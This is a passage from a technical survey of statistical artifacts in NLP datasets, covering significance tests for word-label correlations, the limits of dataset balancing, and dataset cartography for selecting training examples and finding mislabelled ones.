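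Some of the most skewed pairs are not artifacts, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. When a phrase starting with "of" follows "have" and a noun, as in "have a cup of tea", it almost always attaches to the noun, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic expressions. This is a fact of English grammar that a parser should learn. The test still flags the pair because the null hypothesis of equal shares does not hold for the task. Someone who knows the language has to remove such cases from the list.

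### Significance is not the size of the effect

The z-score combines the strength of a skew with the number of times the word occurs. Based on Serrano and colleagues' counts, "nobody" has a z-score of about 68 for contradiction. A word with 45% of its occurrences under one label would have the same score if it occurred about 76,000 times. "Nobody" almost determines the label of an example, while the other word would raise the chance of guessing correctly only from 33% to 45%. Serrano and colleagues left out very common function words when they used z-scores to choose features, because these words score high just by being frequent.

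Confidence intervals separate the two quantities. The 95% interval for the share of occurrences with the label is about 58% to 92% for word A and 52% to 54% for word B. A's skew is probably much larger, although the corrected test flags only B. But A's interval is trustworthy only if nobody picked A for its skew. Among 1,000 unbiased words with 20 occurrences each, about six would have at least 16 under a given label by chance.

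With enough data, the test would flag nearly any word, because few words have occurrences split exactly equally among the labels. It is better at ruling out chance correlations than at ranking the words that remain. It would be sensible to test first, then sort the significant words by how skewed they are or by how many labels they would help someone guess.

Serrano and colleagues averaged effect size over the common words in several training sets, measuring how far each word's label shares were from equal. The average gap was 5.7 percentage points in SNLI and 2.2 in MNLI. With MNLI's 392,376 training examples, even a gap that small can be statistically significant for a common word.

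### Occurrences that are not independent

The variance formula assumes that each occurrence of a word is an independent draw, which is often false. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compares fiction by men and by women in the British National Corpus. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's. A chi-squared test, which makes the same independence assumption, gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 of the men's uses are in a single text, and the name appears in only 5 of the 409 texts. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples whole texts with replacement and compares the totals, gives a p-value of 0.78.

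Lijffijt and colleagues then checked how often this problem arises. They divided the texts at random into two groups of 200, so that any difference was due to chance, and repeated this 500 times for 3,302 words. A sound test should then give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6% of the words, including some of the most common and most evenly spread across the texts. The bootstrap and a rank test on counts per text failed for 3.6%, all infrequent words concentrated in a few texts.

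SNLI's sentences are short, so a word rarely occurs many times in one of them. Dependence between occurrences is more likely to come from the workers, who wrote about 230 pairs each on average, because one person's favourite phrase can supply many occurrences with the same label. If B's 10,000 occurrences came in groups of ten that always shared a label, they would amount to only 1,000 independent observations, and the z-score would drop from 6.0 to 1.9.

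Gardner and colleagues count repeated uses of a word within an example separately, which makes this problem slightly worse. Counting the examples that contain the word is an easy improvement. Where a dataset records who wrote each example, resampling by worker, with each worker's examples kept together, would be better still.

Dependence between examples can also hide a skew. Because of how SNLI was collected, words in its premises are spread more evenly across labels than they would be if examples were drawn independently. Counting premise and hypothesis words together therefore makes a skew in the hypotheses harder to detect.

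### Which features should be uninformative

Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. They consider single words uncontroversial, but their scan of the treebank uses pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that the argument about "amazing" also applies to longer expressions. "Very good" usually signals approval, but putting "not" in front of it reverses the meaning, so by the same reasoning "very good" should carry no information either. The choice also depends on the language. A single Turkish word can contain its own negation, so a rule about single words means something different in Turkish than in English.

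Setting p₀ to 1/K makes sense only if the labels are equally common, which they are not in FEVER. Using the label's overall share instead fixes this. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that this change does not affect the framework's claims, but objects that words can correlate with labels even when annotators have no bias.

The word "favorite" has one of the highest z-scores for the neutral label in SNLI, possibly because the premises are photo captions. Serrano and colleagues explain that photographs rarely reveal what anyone likes best, so a hypothesis about someone's favorite toy is usually neither true nor false given the caption. Even a careful worker would produce the same skew. It is still an artifact in the sense that it comes from how the dataset was made, but the cause is the choice of captions rather than anyone's habit of rejecting examples. Serrano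 and colleagues limit the competency assumption to natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, where they think few people would dispute it.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide suspect words into two kinds by how changing the text would affect the correct label. A feature's probability of necessity is the probability that replacing it would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency for a given label is the probability that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the given one. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. Negation is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, if the premise is that a difference grows large over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, which a reader can't recognize without the word "not".

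Joshi and colleagues present this as a disagreement with Gardner and colleagues, whom they read as rejecting any reliance on a single feature. That seems to overstate the original claim. Under the competency assumption, no word may be informative by itself, but "not" can meet that condition and still decide the label in combination with other words. The distinction is still useful for reading a list of significant words. "Cat" and "no" both have high z-scores for contradiction in SNLI, but the scores don't show that a model could safely ignore "cat" in most examples, whereas it has to read "no" and work out what the word negates.

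## Why balancing word counts is not enough

Even when no single word in a dataset predicts the label, a model trained on it may still rely on combinations of words. This limitation applies whether dataset builders even out the word counts by editing examples, by generating new ones and discarding those that add to a skew, or by giving some examples more weight in training. Some correlations between words and labels also come from the language itself, so removing them has a drawback.

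### Editing examples

Gardner and colleagues analysed a procedure in which someone draws an example from a skewed dataset, changes part of it and labels the new version by hand. Two quantities determine how much of a word's skew survives. Among the edited examples that contain the word, the edit sensitivity s is the share whose label changed, and e is the share into which the editor inserted the word. In the model of biased collection described earlier, a word starts with a share of 1/(2 − r) under its favoured label. After editing, the share p′ satisfies

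p′ − 1/2 = (1 − e)(1 − 2s) × [1/(2 − r) − 1/2]

This rearranges the result behind their Proposition 1, which states that the word ends up unbiased if and only if r = 0, e = 1 or s = 1/2. If r = 0, the word already had no skew. If e = 1, every occurrence in the edited data is new, which is hardly possible with real sentences. The remaining option, s = 1/2, is to change the label half the time.

Suppose 80% of a word's occurrences are under one label, and editors inserted a fifth of its occurrences in the edited data. If the edits never change the label, the share under that label falls only to 74%. If they change it half the time, the share is 50%. If they always change it, the share is 26%, so the word now predicts the opposite label almost as strongly as it predicted the original one.

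The proof assumes that words occur independently of one another and that inserting a word is unrelated to changing the label. But an editor making a negative review positive may well replace "awful" with "amazing", so the new occurrences of "amazing" appear in positive reviews and the skew persists. Gardner and colleagues concede that human edits can't meet these assumptions and that a badly designed procedure could add bias to a clean dataset. They offer the proposition as a guideline, recommending that dataset builders change the label about half the time, avoid tying those changes to particular words, and monitor the edit sensitivity and word statistics as the data comes in.

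The idea was tested on existing edits to two datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, and IMDb contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. In BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were skewed towards one label, but nearly all words in the edited questions were within the range expected by chance. Every IMDb edit changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00, and the word statistics of the edited reviews looked no better than those of the originals. Both results fit the formula, although two datasets are weak evidence.

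### Generating and filtering examples

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built new versions of SNLI and MNLI with a filter based on the z-statistic. The filter works through a pool of examples in batches:

1. Compute the z-statistic of every feature for every label in the examples accepted so far.
2. List the 20 features with the highest scores for each label.
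3. Reject any example in the next batch that has a feature on the list for its own label.
4. Accept the others and repeat until the pool is empty.

The features include words and bigrams, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a BERT classifier given only the hypothesis. They capture several of the clues that word counts don't.

Wu and colleagues generated part of the pool with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that they fine-tuned to write labelled sentence pairs. When they fine-tuned it on SNLI in the ordinary way, the filter rejected about 85% of its output. The model had evidently learned the workers' writing habits, so adding its sentences unfiltered would have strengthened the artifacts. They therefore trained it further to avoid them. Because many of the generated labels were wrong, they also kept only pairs whose label a RoBERTa classifier predicted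 with a probability above 0.95. That classifier was trained on the original data, so this step may have favoured examples that fit the old artifacts.

The highest z-statistics fell from over 400 to about 17, but the corrected threshold for SNLI's vocabulary was only about 5, so the new dataset would still fail Gardner and colleagues' test. The word "nothing", for example, is still correlated with the contradiction label.

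Wu and colleagues then trained BERT on several versions of the data. SNLI-hard is the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered original | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Filtered original and filtered generated | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |
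| Full original and filtered generated | 1,142,000 | 90.7% | 81.8% |

Filtering the original data alone lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by more than five points and made no clear difference on SNLI-hard. It discarded more than three quarters of the examples, so the smaller training set may have offset any benefit from removing artifacts. Adding filtered examples to the full original data raised accuracy on SNLI-hard even though all the original artifacts remained, presumably because they made up a smaller share of the data.

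Training on a filtered version of MNLI raised accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, from 54.4% to 67.7%. The gains were smaller for larger models, averaging 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base and about 1.2 for RoBERTa-large across five tests. SNLI-hard and HANS both target artifacts on the filter's list, so they favour the filter. On a wider suite, BERT's average rose from 71.2% to 75.4%, but its score on examples with misspellings, added negation and mismatched lengths barely changed.

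### Balancing words, pairs and longer combinations

A dataset can be perfectly balanced for single words and still let a model avoid the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with four training phrases for sentiment analysis:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Suppose a sentiment dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "not good" and "very bad" negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could learn that "not" reverses the sentiment, but it could also memorise the four pairs. If it did, it would label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it could only guess at "good" on its own.

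Balancing the pairs as well would block this shortcut, but it can also destroy the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky's example is XOR, a function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. To balance the pairs, a dataset builder has to add an example with the same two bits and the opposite label for each input:

| Bits | Correct label | Label of the added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
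| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every pair of bits now occurs equally often with both labels, so the bits no longer help predict the label. Similarly, if the longest document in a text dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n features removes all information about the label, because each whole document is such a combination.

This argument covers only the extreme case, not intermediate levels of balancing. Suppose a label is 1 when an odd number of three bits are 1. The label is balanced for single bits and for pairs, yet the three bits together determine it. Schwartz and Stanovsky ask whether natural language has a similar intermediate level and whether any algorithm could find it, but don't claim to know.

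Serrano and colleagues encountered the problem of pairs in practice. They weighted the examples, rather than adding or deleting any, so that the weighted label shares of every word with at least 100 occurrences were as close to equal as possible. This reduced the skew in SNLI and two other datasets but failed on MNLI. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but they were still more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it didn't. The same was true of models with no pretraining, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

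The researchers suggest two reasons. First, weighting does not add variety. Only 13 of the SNLI examples with "nobody" are not contradictions. Balancing that word alone would require giving each of them about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and a model would still train on only 13 different non-contradictions containing the word. Second, the reweighting that balanced single words strengthened the correlations between bigrams and labels, and a large model can recover much of the original skew from those bigrams.

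### Knowledge that balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. People leave much of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults. In 2022, when Schwartz and Stanovsky wrote, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, unless the context was the year 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, although some gifts disappoint. A model trained on a dataset in which gifts were equally likely to please and to disappoint would not learn this default, and could not make a good guess when the text was unclear.

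"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" argues that models should have default assumptions, except for social stereotypes such as associations between professions and gender. Its suggested alternatives to balancing include training on more negation and sarcasm and letting a model decline to answer. In one informal test, a RoBERTa sentiment classifier was given the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or criticism. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence.

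Their argument is stronger for training data than for test data. A balanced test set leaves intact what a model has learned about presidents or gifts, and only stops it from scoring well by using the default every time, which is what Gardner and colleagues wanted from a test of language understanding. But a test with as many disappointing gifts as welcome ones would be a poor guide to the model's performance on ordinary text.

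### When a word predicts the label and when it affects it

Eisenstein calls a word informative if it is correlated with the label, and calls the label invariant to a word if replacing that word would never change the correct label. These properties are easy to confuse, but he uses a toy grammar to show that neither implies anything about the other.

Each sentence in the grammar has a subject, a linking phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The subject is pizza or sushi, and the label is the sentiment. The parameter α, between −1 and 1, sets how often each subject goes with each sentiment:

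| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The share of pizza sentences that are positive is therefore (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.6 it is 80%, so "pizza" is a good clue to the label, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. Eisenstein considers correlations like this the ones worth removing, because they could easily reverse among reviewers with different tastes.

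Two further parameters, β₊ and β₋, control negation:

| Sentiment | Plain linking phrase ("was") | Negated linking phrase ("wasn't") |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | positive adjective, probability β₊ | negative adjective, probability 1 − β₊ |
| Negative | negative adjective, probability β₋ | positive adjective, probability 1 − β₋ |

If both parameters are 0.9, a tenth of the sentences under each label contain negation, so negation does not help predict the label. But positive adjectives appear in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones. In general, negation is uninformative when β₊ = β₋, and the adjective is uninformative when β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ = β₋ = 1/2, which is the pattern of the four phrases above, with "very" in place of the plain linking phrase. Half of all favourable reviews would then have to use wording like "wasn't disappointing", which is true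 of few real collections.

In that perfectly balanced case, neither negation nor the adjective predicts the label, but changing either one reverses it. Word counts would not distinguish them from a subject that really is irrelevant. Eisenstein concludes that making this distinction requires knowledge of the task. He also notes that his two criteria treat negation and adjectives alike, so neither explains why researchers worry more about a model that relies on "not" than about one that relies on "delicious".

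Joshi and colleagues call words like "not" necessary but not sufficient for the label. They tested whether balancing affects such features differently from irrelevant ones. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to a quarter of MNLI's hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. Their necessary feature was lexical overlap, since changing a shared word usually changes whether the premise entails the hypothesis. They equalised the labels among examples with the feature and among those without it, then trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other.

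When the feature was "!!", accuracy was similar in both groups. When it was word overlap, models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in their training data. The researchers point out that the two groups require different skills. A high-overlap entailment may depend on recognizing a synonym, such as "entire week" for "whole week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

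This seems a harsh test of balancing, because the models had seen only one of the groups, and a balanced dataset would normally include both. But it does show that equal label shares don't make examples with and without a feature equally hard. Joshi and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations still contained information about overlap after balancing. A simple classifier could detect overlap from them with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before balancing. Removing this information sharply reduced accuracy on the task, while removing the information about "!!" did little harm.

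### When partial balancing helps

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve performance on new data, but they object to treating it as a complete solution. The measured results mostly support their view.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained a network to tell small digits from large ones in images of handwritten digits. They added a strip of red or blue noise to the top of each image, and the colour was correlated with the answer. On test images without that correlation, the network's worst-group accuracy was 38.0%. Balancing the colours in the training data raised it to 83.6%. But when the researchers also added a green cross whose position was correlated with the answer, and balanced only the colours, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%.

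Schrouff and colleagues also tested balancing on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. The planted artifact was a suffix on common words such as "the". Balancing it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%, but accuracy on the training distribution was 57.4%, compared with 65.8% for a model trained on data balanced only for the labels. They argue that the outcome depends on the causal relationships among the label, the artifact and the input, which the counts don't show.

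Chest X-rays provide a larger test, with an artifact that nobody planted. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined X-rays from pairs of hospital datasets. Disease rates differed between datasets (pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one and 1.3% in another), so the hospital an image came from was a clue to the diagnosis. From a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels, a network could identify which of four datasets an image came from 73% of the time.

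The researchers trained models for nine diagnostic labels and measured the lowest accuracy among sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals. In 47 of 108 cases, adding the second hospital's images made this worst-group accuracy lower than training on one hospital alone. They then balanced the data by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital where the disease was rarer until it was equally common in both. The results depended on whether the second hospital had been harmful in the first place:

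- Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but only 33 of those 45 then beat a single hospital.
- In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered accuracy in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

Accuracy fell in 27% of tasks, but in only 16% when Compton and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed. Loss of data therefore explains some of the failures, but not all. They could balance by hospital only because they knew where each image came from. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that the labels needed to balance groups are often unknown or difficult to obtain.

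Even with perfect balance, a model can still put weight on the feature. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for linear models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and they assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose that there are four examples, each with one genuine feature of its own and a value of a shared suspect feature:

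| Example | Label | Suspect feature | Size of genuine feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each value of the suspect feature occurs once with each label, so on its own it does not predict the label. If its weight is w, the genuine features must supply the rest of each example's score, and the sum of squared weights is 3.5w² − 3w + 2.5. This is lowest at w = 3/7, not at zero. In examples 1 and 4, the genuine features have small values and would need large weights. The suspect feature agrees with the label in both examples, so giving it some weight reduces the sum.

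Khani and Liang found that removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. In one of their worked examples, removing the second of two such features raised the weight on the first from 2/3 to 1.

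## Dataset cartography: mapping examples by confidence and variability

Unlike word counts, the method in *Dataset Cartography* needs no list of features. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues sort examples by how a model learns them, in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset in the ordinary way.
2. After each epoch, record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of every training example.
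3. For each example, compute the mean of these probabilities, called its confidence, and their standard deviation, called its variability.
4. Plot the examples with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical one. The result is a data map.

If there are E epochs and p_e is the probability after epoch e, the two statistics are

μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²]

The "correct" label is whichever label the dataset contains, even if an annotator made a mistake. Three invented examples show the main patterns:

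| Region | Probability after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.958 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Hard-to-learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Neither statistic depends on the order of the values. If the ambiguous example's probability had risen steadily through the same five values, from 0.2 to 0.9, its place on the map would be the same. High variability can therefore occur either because the model learned an example late or because its prediction kept changing.

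Most examples in SNLI and WinoGrande are easy to learn. The regions have no fixed borders. For each region used in their experiments, the researchers ranked the examples by one statistic and took the top or bottom third, so the "hard-to-learn" third (lowest confidence) and the "ambiguous" third (highest variability) can overlap. The maps' characteristic curved shape is partly arithmetic, because variability cannot exceed √[μ(1 − μ)], where μ is confidence. This limit is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.20 at a confidence of 0.958.

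### Training on one region

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four datasets with RoBERTa-large, then trained new models from scratch on a third of each dataset. They tested the models on examples from the same source and on an out-of-distribution set. For WinoGrande, this was the older Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). For SNLI, it was NLI Diagnostics, a set of hand-written sentence pairs. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and its out-of-distribution set, Adversarial SQuAD, adds distracting sentences. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

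| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC | SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third gave better results than training on the full dataset on all three out-of-distribution sets, and nearly equal or slightly better results in distribution. On MNLI, the fourth dataset, the ambiguous third also gave a higher score on NLI Diagnostics, 66.9% compared with 65.0% for the full dataset. Training on the easiest third of WinoGrande gave worse results than training on a random third, with 69.4% in distribution and 83.9% on WSC. Selecting examples by forgetting events, which count how often a model gets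 an example wrong after getting it right, gave 75.5% in distribution and 84.8% on WSC.

Some of these differences are small. WSC has 424 questions here, so the gain from 86.0% to 87.6% is about seven questions. The SNLI figures are the best of three runs instead of the average. WinoGrande's own evaluation questions had also passed through the filter described earlier, which discards predictable problems, so they may favour models trained on harder examples. But the pattern is the same across four datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The method saves no computation the first time, because drawing the map requires training on all the data.

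Training on ambiguous examples alone does not always work. Models trained on ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande containing 17% of the data or less performed at chance level, even after several restarts. Random subsets of the same sizes still worked, except at 1%. When easy examples replaced a tenth of the 17% ambiguous subset, the model learned successfully and performed better in distribution than one trained on a random 17%. Replacing too many made performance worse again.

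### Finding wrong labels

To test whether low confidence indicates a wrong label, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, all from the easy region, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved to lower confidence. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped examples from clean ones perfectly, while one using only variability had an F1 score of 70%. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that are flagged.

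This was an easy test because the model had found these examples simple before the flip, so the new labels contradicted what it would otherwise have predicted with high probability. Real mistakes are more likely in examples that people also find difficult. In SNLI's development set, where several people labelled each example, annotators often disagreed about the low-confidence examples.

The researchers therefore applied the classifier to the original labels. It flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000. Two of the researchers then relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. For WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%. In one clear mistake from SNLI's hard-to-learn region, the premise describes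 photographers taking pictures of a girl, the hypothesis is that the subject is a boy, and the label is entailment.

### What the map reveals about artifacts

Gardner and colleagues balanced the labels among SNLI's ambiguous examples, then ran their significance test on them. Far fewer words were significantly correlated with a label than in a random sample of the same size. This was true of both rare words with a strong skew and common words with a slight one.

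This is probably because a model quickly learns to label hypotheses with "nobody" as contradictions, so these examples end up in the easy region and the selection leaves them out. Gardner and colleagues warn that this can remove such a word from the data almost entirely. The test cannot flag a word that no longer occurs, but a model trained on the remaining examples has little chance to learn what the word means.

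The easy region can also include examples without artifacts. In one easy SNLI pair, the premise describes a girl examining a rock and the hypothesis describes two men drafting a speech. Comparing the two sentences is enough to see that the scenes differ. A pair that the model solves from the word "sleeping" could have the same confidence and variability. Gururangan and colleagues counted an example as easy if a hypothesis-only classifier got it right. They advised against simply deleting the easy examples, because these contain important kinds of inference and the remaining hard examples might have artifacts of their own.

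It is less clear where bias-conflicting examples, on which an artifact points to a wrong label, fall on the map. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) plotted 10,000 examples that a deliberately weak model got wrong with high certainty and 10,000 that it got right with high certainty. The first group fell in the hard-to-learn region and the second in the easy-to-learn region. *WANLI* (2022), which built a new inference dataset from ambiguous examples, instead suggests that counterexamples to spurious correlations look ambiguous because models take more epochs to learn them.

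A bias-conflicting example can be either ambiguous or hard to learn. If the model gives its gold label probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95 over five epochs, its confidence is 0.44 and its variability is 0.37, so it is ambiguous. If the model never learns it, the probabilities stay low and it is hard to learn. The same example could therefore change region with a larger model or a longer training run.

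This makes it risky to remove wrong labels by deleting the hard region. Label errors and bias-conflicting examples both have labels that go against the usual pattern, and some examples are both. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, found an SNLI training pair in which the premise describes a man standing next to a woman and the hypothesis, "Nobody is standing", is labelled neutral. It is one of the few examples with "nobody" that are not labelled as contradictions, and its label is clearly wrong. Someone has to read the examples to tell the useful exceptions from the mistakes.

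### Dependence on the model, the seed and the number of epochs

A data map depends on the model trained to produce it. Swayamdipta and colleagues also mapped SNLI with weaker models, including one that ignores word order. These maps had a similar overall shape to the stronger model's map, but their regions were less distinct, and an individual example could fall in a different region.

Repeating the training with a different random seed also moves examples on the map. Across five seeds on WinoGrande, the average correlation between runs was at least 0.75 for both statistics. This agreement is fairly high for the map as a whole but less reassuring for a subset selected from it. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that about three in ten examples in one run's top third were missing from another's.

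Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, used 40 training runs of an image classifier to study how much several difficulty scores vary between runs. The scores included the average loss over training, which is closely related to confidence. When they averaged each score over five runs and split the data in half by the result, 5% to 20% of the examples changed halves from one set of five runs to another. Scores generally varied more for harder examples, and changing the network's architecture shifted the scores of many examples by more than chance would explain.

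The number of epochs matters because networks eventually memorise much of their training data. Suppose an example's probability is 0.1 and 0.3 after the first two epochs and 0.99 from then on. After five epochs, its confidence is 0.67 and its variability 0.39. After twenty, they are 0.91 and 0.24, so the example has moved towards the easy region although the model has learned nothing new about it. Within a normal run, the number of epochs seems less important, since Swayamdipta and colleagues found that stopping early gave values that correlated well with those from a full run.

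Some variants of the method define the axes differently. *SOI Matters* (2025), which tracks how examples move between learning categories, describes confidence as the average of the model's highest predicted probability. Under that definition, a mislabelled example can have high confidence, because the model may assign a probability near 1 to a different label. Swayamdipta and colleagues instead use the probability of the dataset's label, so low confidence can reveal labelling mistakes.

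### Later tests on classifiers

Bishnu and Gondoputro repeated the SNLI selection with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa. The ambiguous third gave 88.9% accuracy on SNLI's test set, compared with 89.8% for the full data and 87.9% for a random third. They call this test set out-of-distribution, but its examples come from the same source as the training data, so the results do not test the main claim of the original experiments. The hard-to-learn third gave 58.6%, compared with 91.8% for RoBERTa-large with its own hard-to-learn third. An equal mix of the hardest and most ambiguous examples gave 40.2%. The researchers suspect that wrong labels were partly responsible.

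Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, tested data maps as a way to clean three Russian datasets. They trained a Russian version of BERT for ten epochs, removed the examples with the lowest confidence and trained again. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random. The scores below are F1 averaged over the labels:

| Dataset | Training examples | Nothing removed | Lowest confidence removed | Random examples removed |
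|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum posts | 49,123 | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 8,524 | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Textual entailment | 2,337 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Removing low-confidence examples hurt performance less than removing random ones, but it never improved on training with the full dataset. Performance on the entailment data dropped sharply after the random removal of just 256 examples, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. On the acceptability data, 1,160 of the 1,234 removed examples had the less common "unacceptable" label, so low confidence may have reflected the rarity of the label as much as mistakes in the data.

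Training on the most ambiguous examples does not always work better than training on a random sample. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) compared human-written datasets with ones written by language models. On the human-written version of SST-5, which grades the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, training on the most ambiguous third gave worse results than training on a random third, both on the original test set and on Yelp reviews. The third that the model labelled correctly in the most epochs did best, with 59.3% against 58.1% for the full data. Neighbouring grades such as "positive" and "very positive" are hard to tell apart, so high variability in SST-5 may often reflect a debatable label.

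A selection rule that works on human-written examples may fail on examples generated by language models. Training on the highest-confidence third of the human-written data gave 56.5% accuracy on SST-5, but the same selection from data generated by Llama 3.1 gave 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five labels.

### Data maps for large language models

A classifier chooses one label, but a large language model usually produces an answer token by token. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, replace the probability of the label with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's n tokens:

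p = [p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₙ)]^(1/n)

Confidence and variability are then the mean and standard deviation of p over the epochs, as before. Taking the nth root stops long answers from looking difficult just because they have more token probabilities to multiply. But it can also hide a decisive mistake. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the one that determines the answer has a probability of 0.1, p is still 0.79.

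Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on selections from three multiple-choice datasets. Choosing the examples with the lowest confidence or the highest variability often did no better than choosing at random. On one dataset, Social IQa, variability was among the best methods for both models. They also tried Tülu 3, a broad mixture of instructions and answers. Training on the 1% of examples with the highest variability gave a score of 7.5% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 47.4% for a random 1%. With 5% of the data, the scores were 49.7% and 48.8%. The poor result at 1% resembles the failure of small ambiguous subsets in 2020.

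Their explanation is that difficult examples tend to come from a few parts of the dataset and so cover it poorly. They grouped the examples into clusters by the model's internal representations and measured how far each selection's mix of clusters was from that of the full data. Across the multiple-choice datasets and models, the rank correlation between this distance and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90. They acknowledge that this does not prove causation. The multiple-choice tests were also in distribution, while the clearest advantage of ambiguous examples found in 2020 was on data from other sources.

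Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Cartographer*, had more success with a different rule. They rescale confidence C and variability V to run from 0 to 1, and score each example as

0.5C + 0.5V − 0.2(|C − median C| + |V − median V|)

The rule favours examples that the model can learn but whose probabilities change during training, and it penalises extreme values. To reduce expert labelling, the method first predicts the two statistics from the model's internal representation of each question. Experts then answer the most promising questions, and the method computes the exact statistics for those.

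LLaMA-2-7B averaged 51.5% accuracy on medical benchmarks with this selection, compared with 48.6% with a random selection of the same size and 53.1% with the full data. When the researchers drew the candidates at random and used the map only for the final choice, accuracy was still 51.0%, so the map accounts for most of the gain. In finance, accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 74.6% for random selection. The gain was larger in law, from 35.4% to 44.7%, but nearly all of it came from one of the three legal benchmarks.

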